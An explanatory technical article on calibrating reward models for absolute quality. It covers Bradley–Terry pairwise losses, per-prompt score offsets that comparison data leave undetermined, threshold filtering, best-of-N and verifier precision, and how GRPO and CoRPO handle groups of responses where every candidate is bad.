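# Calibrating reward models so that scores measure absolute quality: pointwise losses and zero-mean constraints

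## Reward models, comparisons and scores

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of large language models use it in place of human judgment. People cannot read every response that a language model produces during training, so they judge a sample, and the reward model learns from those judgments and scores the rest. Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which an annotator picks the better of two responses. A score learned this way is useful for choosing between responses to the same prompt, but its meaning on its own is much less clear. A response that scores 2.3 might be good, passable, or only the least bad of several poor ones. Calibrating a reward model for absolute quality means giving its scores a fixed meaning.

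Here, r(x, y) is a reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The policy is the language model that generates the responses.

### How developers build one

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual way to build a reward model. The developer starts with an ordinary language model, which outputs probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The developer then adds a small linear layer that turns the network's internal vector at the last token of the response into a single number. This design doesn't bound the number or give it a unit.

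OpenAI's InstructGPT models made the method widely known. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses written by hired labelers, called demonstrations. Labelers then ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the policy so that its responses scored higher.

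### Why annotators compare

Marks out of ten are hard to compare across annotators, because one person may give a 7 to a response that another gives a 5. Averaging the marks mixes the quality of the response with each annotator's habits. A comparison avoids this, since a strict marker and a generous one can still agree on which response is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They found comparisons easier for people to give than numerical scores "in some domains", and just as useful for learning. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average.

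*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the two formats directly by having the same people judge the same items both ways, though the items were Chinese paintings, not text. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all experts produce the same ranking and 0 when their rankings have nothing in common. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalized the number of judgments in each format.

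Something similar seems to hold for language models used as judges. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two such judges agreed on the better of two candidates in 74.6% of cases when each scored the candidates separately, and in 87.7% when each compared them directly. For two particular traits of the advice, separate scoring needed about seven calls to the judge per candidate to reach the same reliability that comparison reached with 1.6. Separate scores were much more reliable for overall quality than for these traits, so the case for comparisons depends on what the annotator is judging.

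Some evidence also suggests that the two formats measure slightly different things. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for responses shown one at a time, and again for responses shown in pairs. When the researchers converted both sets of ratings into rankings, the two were inconsistent on 58% of 500 comparisons. They attribute this to annotators attending to different qualities of a response when they see it next to another. If so, comparisons differ from ratings in more than their lower noise, and anyone who trains on both kinds of label should expect some conflict between them.

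Comparisons are also noisy. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. And a comparison shows only that the annotator preferred one response to the others in the set. Lambert points out that the annotator will mark one response as "chosen" even if all of them are wrong.

### From comparisons to a loss

To train on such choices, developers need a formula that links scores to the probability of a choice. Nearly all of them take it from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of 1952 for paired contests. It gives each item a positive strength p and assumes that item 1 beats item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Scores can be negative, so one writes each strength as p = exp(r). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r₁) then gives

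P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that passes through 0.5 at t = 0. Chess ratings work on the same principle, as Christiano and colleagues note: the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

The formula assumes that each response has one true value, that each annotator sees this value with some personal bias and picks whichever response looks better, and that the difference between the annotator's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*). A Gaussian distribution would instead give the model Thurstone proposed in 1927, whose S-curve has a slightly different shape. Sun and colleagues also point out that reward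 modeling is very different from a tournament. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, 130 models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, easily enough to estimate a strength for each. A response in a reward model's training data typically appears in a single comparison, so its strength can't be estimated from its record and the reward model has to predict it from the text.

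Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. Write y⁺ for the response that the annotator preferred and y⁻ for the other one. Maximizing the probability of the choice is the same as minimizing its negative logarithm, which gives the pairwise loss:

L_pair = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 1 / (1 + 0.449) = 0.690, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 69%. The loss is −log 0.690 = 0.371, using natural logarithms. If the scores were swapped, the difference would be −0.8, the probability 0.310 and the loss 1.171. Two equal scores give a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Each training step changes the network slightly to widen the gap in the annotator's favor, and this effect weakens as the gap grows. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give a loss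 of 0.371, because the loss depends only on the difference.

A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, and the team averaged the loss over those pairs.

A pointwise loss, by contrast, compares the score of one response with a label z for that response alone, such as 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable, and a common form of it is the binary cross-entropy that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give in their survey:

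L_point = −[z log σ(r(x, y)) + (1 − z) log(1 − σ(r(x, y)))].

Here the score enters by itself, so the labels push it toward a definite level.

### What developers do with the score

How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-N sampling generates N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, so the scores only have to rank responses to the same prompt correctly. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the selected response unchanged. From this, Sun and colleagues conclude that the Bradley–Terry model is one workable choice among several, and that an ordinary classifier can also work.

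Reinforcement learning asks for somewhat more. Here training raises the probability of responses that score well, and the danger is over-optimization: the policy drifts toward odd responses that the reward model happens to overrate. The standard precaution is a penalty for leaving the starting policy π₀. The policy π then maximizes the average, over prompts and its own responses, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

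The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly this difference is penalized. With β = 0.1, a response that has become 20 times as likely as it was under π₀ loses 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, from its score. The sizes of the gaps between scores now matter as well as the order of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

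Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. It samples and scores a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean from each score and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the response's probability. For example, if four responses score 3, 1, 1 and −1, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The two responses that score 1 have an advantage of zero, so they are not reinforced even though their scores are positive.

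Developers also use scores to filter training data. In the procedure that Liu and colleagues outline, a language model generates examples, the reward model screens them, and the accepted ones become training data for the next round. Keeping only the best response to each prompt is best-of-N again. But if the developer keeps every response that scores above a fixed threshold, such as 1.5, then a 1.5 on a chemistry question has to represent about the same quality as a 1.5 on a poem.

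Last, a system can use the score to decide whether to answer at all. It returns its best candidate if that candidate's score is above a threshold, and otherwise declines, tries a stronger model or passes the question to a person. The order of the candidates doesn't help with this decision, because even the best one may not be good enough.

### Three meanings of "absolute"

People who want an absolute score may want any of three properties. The first is that scores are comparable across prompts, so that a higher score means a better response for its prompt even when the responses answer different prompts. The second is that the sign is meaningful, with acceptable responses scoring above zero and the rest below. A response is acceptable if it meets a stated minimum standard, regardless of the alternatives. The third, and most demanding, is that a known function of the score, such as σ(r), gives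 the probability that the response is acceptable, so that about 70% of the responses assigned a probability of 70% are acceptable.

A model can have comparability without a meaningful sign. Suppose that experts mark four responses out of 10, with 6 as the pass mark, and that a reward model gives these scores:

| Prompt | Response | Expert mark | Acceptable? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize this letter | A | 9 | yes | 2.5 |
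| Summarize this letter | B | 7 | yes | 1.5 |
| Is this dose safe for a child? | C | 5 | no | 0.5 |
| Is this dose safe for a child? | D | 3 | no | −0.5 |

The scores follow the marks perfectly, both within and across prompts. But C has a positive score even though it is not acceptable, so a system that answers whenever the score is above zero would give a parent bad advice about a dose. Subtracting 1 from every score would put zero exactly at the pass mark. The developer needs the marks to know this, because the order of the responses doesn't show where the experts draw the line.

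In the painting study, the experts had compared paintings only within a category, so the scores had arbitrary units and a landscape's score could not be compared with a figure painting's. To put every painting on the same scale from 1 to 5, Zhao and colleagues picked paintings on which the experts' ratings agreed closely, used them as anchors, and fitted one curve through the anchors of all categories. Without the anchors, the average gap between the scores from two different fitting methods rose from 0.157 to 0.282 points. The common scale still has no pass mark, so someone would have to decide whether a score of 3.4 is good enough for a given purpose.

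A zero point doesn't necessarily separate good responses from bad ones either. Before reinforcement learning, the InstructGPT team shifted their reward model's scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. A response scoring just below zero was then slightly worse than a typical demonstration by the model's estimate, so it may well be acceptable.

Even if the sign of a score reliably separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones, the score may not give an accurate probability that a response is acceptable. Suppose that a reward model gives a score of 0.5 to a thousand responses, and that reviewers accept 900 of them. The positive sign is right for most of these responses, but σ(0.5) gives a probability of 0.62, while the true rate is 0.90. A developer who only wants to discard responses that are probably bad can mostly ignore this gap, but it matters when one kind of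 error does more harm than the other. If returning an unacceptable response does nine times as much harm as withholding an acceptable one, the system should answer only when the chance of acceptability is above 90%, and a reliable sign alone is not enough to identify those responses.

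## What comparison data leave undetermined

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores, and this leaves the level of the scores open. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, state the problem in one line. Take any reward model r and add a number C(x), the prompt offset, which may vary from prompt to prompt but is the same for every response to a given prompt:

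r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x).

For any two responses to x, the offset then cancels:

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = [r(x, y⁺) + C(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + C(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

On every pair, the two models predict the same probability, so they pick the same winner and have the same loss. More comparisons of this kind therefore can't distinguish the models, whether they are used for training or held out for testing.

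Suppose a reward model gives two responses to prompt A scores of 3.1 and 2.1, and two responses to prompt B scores of −0.4 and −1.4. The difference is 1 in both cases, so the model gives the higher-scoring response a probability of σ(1) = 0.731 of winning. If the annotators chose that response, the loss is 0.313 per pair. These scores make even the worse response to A look much better than the better response to B. Subtracting 3.5 from both of A's scores makes them the same as B's, and subtracting 7 instead makes B's responses look better than A's. Neither change affects the loss, so all three sets of scores fit the annotators' choices equally well.

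Full rankings and ties don't determine the offset either. The Plackett–Luce model, the usual model for full rankings, picks the winner first, then the runner-up from the remaining responses, and so on, with probabilities proportional to exp(r). Adding an offset C(x) to every score multiplies each exp(r) by exp(C(x)), which cancels in each probability. The standard models for ties also use only the difference between scores, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains. A tie is evidence that two responses should have similar scores, but both could be excellent or both could be useless.

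### One constant or one for every prompt

Statisticians have long known a milder version of this problem. In a tournament, adding the same constant to every player's score changes no predicted result, so the Bradley–Terry model determines the scores only up to one constant. This is fairly harmless because the gap between any two players is still known. If a reward model's scores were uncertain only in this way, a developer could have experts label some responses acceptable or unacceptable, find the score that best separates the two groups, and use it as the threshold for every prompt.

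The tournament has a single constant only if a chain of games links every pair of players. Adding the differences along the chain gives the gap between the two players at its ends. If the members of two chess clubs never play each other, each club has its own constant, and the games show who is strongest in each club but not which club is stronger. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, suggest analyzing such groups separately.

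In a typical preference dataset, annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the data can't determine a constant added to the scores of all responses to that prompt. A dataset with 33,000 prompts, about the size of InstructGPT's, therefore leaves 33,000 constants undetermined. Every new prompt that a user types adds another, and no single score threshold can correct for all of them.

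Comparisons between responses to different prompts would help determine the prompts' relative offsets. If an annotator compares response y₁ to prompt x₁ with response y₂ to prompt x₂, adding an offset C(x) to every score for prompt x changes the score difference by C(x₁) − C(x₂), which affects the loss. With enough of these comparisons, only one constant for the whole dataset would remain undetermined. Sun and colleagues argue for collecting them, and find no inherent advantage in restricting annotators to one prompt at a time. But annotators would have to make stranger judgments, such as whether a summary of a letter is better than an answer about a child's medicine.

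Statisticians pick the remaining constant by convention so that they can report definite numbers. They either set one player's score to zero and use that player as a reference, or make all the scores sum to zero. Wu and colleagues recommend the second option and prove that, among linear constraints of this kind, it gives the smallest total variance of the estimated scores. With a reference player, every score is a difference from that player, so if that player has few games on record, all the other scores become more uncertain.

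This is a good reason to prefer the zero-mean convention, but a score of zero still marks only the average of whoever took part, not a fixed level of skill. If three players have scores of 1, 0 and −1, and a much stronger player joins with a score of 4 on the same scale, the mean rises to 1. The convention then subtracts 1 from every score, which leaves the original three with 0, −1 and −2. The best of them has gone from above average to exactly average without playing any differently. Applied to each prompt separately, the same convention would give the two responses to prompt A scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and the two responses to prompt B the same scores, whatever their absolute quality.

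### What comparisons do fix

The differences between scores for the same prompt do have a definite meaning under the Bradley–Terry model. Solving its formula for the difference gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the probability that an annotator prefers y₁. The right-hand side is the log-odds of the preference. A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a difference of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1. Differences also add up. If annotators prefer the first response to the second at 3 to 1, and the second to the third at 2 to 1, the model implies that they prefer the first to the third at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time.

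The difference between two scores measures how reliably annotators prefer one response to the other, which is not quite the same as how much better it is. Nearly everyone might prefer an answer without a glaring typo, while only a few annotators might notice that one of two proofs is wrong. The typo would then produce the larger difference in score.

Estimating even the differences between scores requires enough data. If a response wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as its score rises, so the best-fitting score is infinite. This is the normal case in reward modeling, where each response is compared only once. The differences stay finite and informative only because developers limit how far training goes and because one network scores all the responses, so training on one pair also changes its scores for others.

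Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask what training recovers if we don't assume that true scores exist. They start from the preference probabilities, meaning how often y beats y′ for prompt x when the data contain that pair. They prove that minimizing the pairwise loss finds the Bradley–Terry model whose probabilities are closest to these in KL divergence, weighted by how often each pair occurs. If the real preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model, an ideal learner with unlimited data recovers the probabilities exactly for the pairs that the data cover. If they don't, for instance because annotators prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, the learner recovers only the closest Bradley–Terry approximation.

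In a synthetic test of the second case, the researchers altered the preferences so that no set of scores could reproduce them. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about as close to the best available scores as in a control run with unaltered preferences. But the predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, versus 2.8 in the control.

They also give a formula for the score in one special case. Suppose that the preferred response comes from a distribution p₊(y | x) and the rejected one, independently, from p₋(y | x). The probability of seeing y beat y′ is then proportional to p₊(y | x) p₋(y′ | x), and that of seeing y′ beat y is proportional to p₊(y′ | x) p₋(y | x). The log of the ratio between them is the difference between two scores of the form

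r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)).

So the score measures how much more common a response is among the winners for its prompt than among the losers. A score of zero in this formula means that the response is equally common in both groups, but the responses in both groups could be good or bad. The pairwise loss doesn't determine even this zero point, because the formula fits the comparisons just as well with C(x) added.

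Pukdee and colleagues' guarantees on learning from limited data likewise cover only score differences between responses to the same prompt. The error shrinks when the training comparisons are informative about the pairs that matter at test time. Pukdee and colleagues call this property connectivity and define it using only how scores vary between such responses. A model could therefore satisfy the guarantee even with a different arbitrary constant added to all its scores for each prompt.

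### Where a trained network's offsets come from

A trained reward model still gives every response a definite score, so training must have produced some offset C(x). The final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, plus a constant if the design includes one. The constant cancels in every comparison, so the pairwise loss never changes it, and it keeps its initial value unless the developer uses a regularizer that shrinks the weights toward zero. If training changes only the final layer, the same is true of the weight on any feature that is identical for both responses, such as the language of the prompt. But training usually changes the earlier layers too, which changes the features and shifts the offsets in ways that are hard to predict.

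Shared weights can also make the offsets informative. Suppose one feature measures factual errors. The network learns from comparisons to give it a negative weight, because the response with fewer errors tends to win. The same weight applies to every prompt, so if all the responses to a prompt are full of errors, they all get low scores. Training doesn't target this difference between prompts, but it may well be right. However, the network could just as easily have learned a weight on length or formatting, which would shift the scores of whole prompts for bad reasons.

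Chance differences between training runs can change the level of a reward model's scores more than the gap between two responses. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models independently on the same data with the same settings, then compared their scores for the same responses on a scale from 1 to 20. For reasoning prompts, the variance of the preferred response's score averaged 4.71, a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, while the variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores averaged only 0.09. For chat prompts the variances were 4.22 and 2.37, so the models also disagreed a good deal about the gap. The figures don't show how much of the disagreement about level comes from one constant per model and how much from separate offsets for each prompt.

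Still, the levels carry some information about quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six reward models, they pooled all the responses and kept the 30% with the highest scores. The selected responses had an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then removed most of each prompt's level by subtracting the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This left the order within every prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

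Three of the six models had learned only from comparisons, so their training objective had not rewarded them for getting the levels right. They lost 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 points. Tulu-3 lost the least, and it is the only one of the three with no reported training on HelpSteer or its successor HelpSteer2. Its levels carried useful information about which prompts had better responses, presumably through the kind of sharing described above.

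The same researchers also found signs of arbitrary offsets. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores, but for practically none of the variation in human ratings. Most of the reward models also gave lower scores on average to responses to longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, although people rated those responses about the same. Raw score levels therefore mix real information with arbitrary offsets, and comparison data alone can't show how much of each they contain.

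### Which uses depend on the offset

Best-of-N is safe, because adding C(x) to all N scores leaves the highest one highest.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is also safe, at least in its ideal result. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give the standard formula for the policy that maximizes the penalized reward:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

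where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Replacing r with r + C(x) multiplies the numerator by exp(C(x) / β). It multiplies every term of Z(x) by the same factor, so the factor cancels. If prompt A has only its two responses, the starting policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and β = 1, then the best policy gives the first response a probability of 0.731 whether the scores are 3.1 and 2.1 or −0.4 and −1.4.

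Banerjee and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different argument. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to 1, so training can raise some only by lowering others. Adding the same offset to the reward of every response therefore changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount and doesn't affect how policies rank.

A large offset can make training toward that optimum noisier, because training estimates the direction of improvement from a small sample of responses. If every response scores around 100, training strongly pushes up the probability of even a poor response when it is sampled. Algorithms usually subtract a baseline from the scores to reduce this noise.

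In GRPO the baseline is the group's mean score. An offset adds C(x) to every score and to the mean, and doesn't change the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. Scores of 13, 11, 11 and 9 give the same advantages as the 3, 1, 1 and −1 in the earlier example. The drawback is that when every response in a group is bad, the least bad one still gets a positive advantage.

The constant C(x) affects any use that compares a score with a fixed number. The condition r(x, y) + C(x) > t is the same as r(x, y) > t − C(x), so a threshold that looks constant changes from prompt to prompt. With a threshold of zero, a system would answer prompt A from the example and decline prompt B. Subtracting 3.5 would make it decline both, though the new scores fit the comparisons equally well. The table shows the effect of using one constant for the whole dataset and the effect of using a different constant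 for each prompt.

| Use of the scores | Same constant for all prompts | Separate constant for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N choice | no effect | no effect |
| Optimum of KL-penalized reinforcement learning | no effect | no effect |
| GRPO advantages | no effect | no effect |
| Keeping the top 30% of responses to many prompts | no effect | changes the selection |
| Using average reward to find hard prompts | no effect on their order | changes their order |
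| Filtering or abstaining at a fixed threshold | changes the result, but moving the threshold repairs it | changes the result, and no single threshold repairs it |

This also affects combining several reward models, because the median or minimum of their scores means little if each model has its own offsets.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried moving a threshold from one dataset to another. For each of the six models, they set a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer prompts. The same threshold kept 26% to 35% on the other half, and 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Some of this increase may reflect better responses, since those in HelpSteer2 came from different sources, but a developer can't tell from the threshold alone.

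Accuracy on comparisons does not reveal such problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute utility. The first check is unaffected by C(x). In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same rated responses. One version learned the full ratings, and the other learned only each rating's difference from the average for its prompt. The second version ordered slightly more held-out pairs correctly, 76.1% against 75.3%. But when each version picked the top 30% of responses across all prompts, the second version's picks had an average rating 0.118 points lower.

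## When every candidate is bad

In an all-bad candidate set, every response to the prompt is unacceptable. Comparisons and group averages work the same way on such a set as on any other, so one response still comes out best. This causes different problems when annotators label data, when a system selects an answer, and when reinforcement learning updates the policy.

### A forced choice in annotation

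Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child. One response recommends twice the safe dose and the other ten times. An annotator who has to pick one will pick the first, and the dataset labels it "chosen", just as it would label an excellent answer that beat a good one.

The pairwise loss works here because the first response is less bad, and the loss only widens the gap between the two scores. The problem arises when someone later uses the chosen responses by themselves, as examples for a language model to imitate or as positive labels for a pointwise loss. Suppose the reward model rightly gives the double dose a score of −1. The pointwise loss is 0.31 with the correct label, z = 0, but 1.31 with the label copied from "chosen", z = 1, and training on that label pushes the score up.

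The chosen response can often be bad even if the annotators make no mistakes. If 30% of a policy's responses are acceptable and the two responses in a pair are independent, both are bad in 0.7² = 49% of pairs, so only 51% of the chosen responses are acceptable. With four responses per prompt, all of them are bad 24% of the time, and with nine, 4%. A "neither is valid" label would let annotators mark these sets.

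Automatic labels can go wrong in a similar way. Developers of reasoning models often generate many solutions and train on those that pass a check, called a verifier, such as unit tests for a program. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that wrong solutions that pass the verifier enter the training data as correct ones. They suspect that a weak model with an imperfect verifier can't produce data good enough to train a competitive reasoning model, though they didn't test this.

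### Best-of-N has to return something

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring response even if all N are bad. If each response independently has a 2% chance of being acceptable, the whole set is bad with probability 0.98^N, which is 85% for N = 8 and 52% for N = 32. Even a perfectly accurate reward model cannot select an acceptable response from these sets.

The formula assumes that every prompt is equally hard. If some prompts are much harder than others, all-bad sets are more common than the formula predicts from the average success rate. The last column below also has an average success rate of 2%, but the policy succeeds 20% of the time on one prompt in ten and never on the rest.

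| N | All-bad sets if every prompt has a 2% success rate | All-bad sets if one prompt in ten has a 20% rate and the rest 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 8 | 85% | 92% |
| 32 | 52% | 90% |
| 128 | 8% | 90% |

Real models look more like the last column. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, all ten out of ten attempts would be wrong for only 4% of them. The measured figure is 39%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

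Switching to another model may not help much. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80 across the 128 MATH problems, and there are 38 problems that each model solves less than 5% of the time. Drawing far more samples can help. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) took 10,000 samples per problem and found many problems that the model solves only rarely. The system then has to find the correct answer among thousands of wrong ones. Iyengar reports that with enough samples from the same Llama model, 98% of the MATH problems have at least one correct answer, but a majority vote picks a correct one for only about 43%.

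### Verifiers that can refuse

A system that checks each candidate against a standard can decline to answer when none passes. How well this works depends on how often the verifier is wrong and on how often the policy is right. Suppose that the policy is right with probability p, and that the verifier accepts a share τ of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct, the precision, is then

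τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

With τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the verifier's precision is 90% on a prompt that the policy answers correctly half the time. On a prompt that the policy answers correctly only 2% of the time, the precision is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. The verifier is the same in both cases, but on the harder prompt about five out of six answers that pass it are wrong.

More samples don't raise this figure. Iyengar proves that if the system picks at random among the accepted candidates, its chance of returning a correct answer is the precision multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts anything. The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the chance of a correct answer can't rise above the precision.

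Real verifiers can have error rates much higher than 10%. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language models acting as judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. Asking more judges didn't help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote over nine calls accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, slightly more than a single judge. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by about a quarter.

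Selecting by score without a threshold is also limited by how precise the scores are at the extreme top of their range, because the highest-scoring response comes from there as the number of candidates, N, grows. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest score from one combined verifier was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, the same method was correct about 43% of the time, less often than a single call to one judge.

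Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect of penalizing wrong answers. They generated 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, and submitted the first one that passed the original tests. They then used a much larger set of tests to check whether it was correct. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a fixed number of points, and submitting nothing scored 0. When a wrong program lost 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with no penalty for computation. Easy problems pass within a few attempts, so later attempts are spent on hard problems, where a larger share of the accepted programs are wrong.

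If a wrong answer loses 4 points, submitting an answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being correct is above 80%. The researchers found that when the penalty is high enough, the best number of attempts is zero. They tested older models, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, on short coding tasks, so the exact numbers may not hold for newer models. The ceiling applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

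### Reinforcing the least bad response

In reinforcement learning, training can reinforce bad responses when every candidate is bad. Suppose four responses get rewards of −2, −1.5, −1 and −0.5, where any reward below zero counts as a failure. GRPO subtracts the mean, −1.25, which leaves −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. The last two responses have positive advantages, so training raises their probability even though both failed.

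Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, state the general condition. Write R(y) for the reward of response y and b_mean for the group's mean reward. A failed response gets a positive advantage whenever

b_mean < R(y) < 0.

This is most likely early in training or on hard tasks, when most responses fail and the mean is very low. In one batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of responses failed but still had a positive advantage.

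Their remedy, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), puts a floor under the baseline:

b = max(R_min_correct, b_mean),

where R_min_correct is the lowest reward that counts as correct. With a floor of 0, the four advantages in the example become −2, −1.5, −1 and −0.5, all negative. If the rewards are instead 1, 0.5, 0.5 and −1, the mean is 0.25, which is above the floor, and CoRPO does the same as GRPO. The policy therefore first learns to avoid failures, and once most of its responses are correct, they compete with one another.

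The floor also changes the advantages in groups that contain a success. With rewards of 1, −1, −1 and −2, GRPO gives the correct response an advantage of 1.75, and CoRPO gives it 1.

It's less obvious that a positive advantage for a failed response does harm. If a policy has a separate adjustable weight for each possible response, training changes the weight of a sampled response by an amount proportional to its advantage minus its probability times the sum of all the advantages. If the four failed responses are the only possible ones and equally likely, CoRPO's advantages sum to −5, and the changes are −2 + 1.25 = −0.75, then −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. GRPO produces the same changes, so when no other responses are possible, giving all four negative advantages has the same effect as giving the better two positive ones.

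The methods differ when the policy could have given responses outside the sample. GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so in this simple picture those responses keep their weights. CoRPO's advantages have a negative sum, which raises those weights. This moves probability from known failures to untried responses, which helps only if the untried ones are better on average. A real network shares parameters between responses, so this is a rough guide at best.

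Adding a prompt offset C(x) to every reward can change CoRPO's advantages, though it leaves GRPO's unchanged. If the reward model scores the four failed responses 3 points higher, their scores become 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The mean is now 1.75, so the floor of 0 has no effect and the last two responses get positive advantages again. CoRPO can keep bad responses from getting positive advantages only if the zero point already separates good from bad.

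### What the CoRPO experiments measured

Garg and colleagues trained the open language model Qwen3-8B to act as a verifier, with separate versions for coding and math. Each verifier read a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, and rated each answer −2, −1, 1 or 2, where −2 meant "very confident that the response is incorrect" and 2 meant very confident that it is correct.

The model produced the ratings, and the reward depended on the difference between them. The reward was 1 if the correct answer's rating was 3 or 4 points higher, and 0.5 if it was 1 or 2 points higher. It was −1 if the ratings were tied or the correct answer's rating was up to 2 points lower, and −2 if it was lower than that. Since a positive reward meant that the verifier had rated the correct answer higher, the researchers set R_min_correct to 0.

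In one of their examples, the first answer to a coding question was correct, but the verifier rated it −1 and the wrong answer 1, and received a reward of −1. The group's mean reward was −1.125, which is what seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 would give. GRPO therefore gave the mistaken verdict an advantage of 0.125, while CoRPO gave it −1.

The results below are percentages. Mean@16 is the average accuracy over 16 attempts, and pass@16 is the share of items on which at least one of the 16 attempts was right.

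| Training | Test | Mean@16, GRPO | Mean@16, CoRPO | Pass@16, GRPO | Pass@16, CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 | 87.8 | 87.2 |
| Coding | Math | 60.2 | 61.7 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| Math | Math | 63.0 | 61.5 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Math | Coding | 47.0 | 47.2 | 83.4 | 83.9 |

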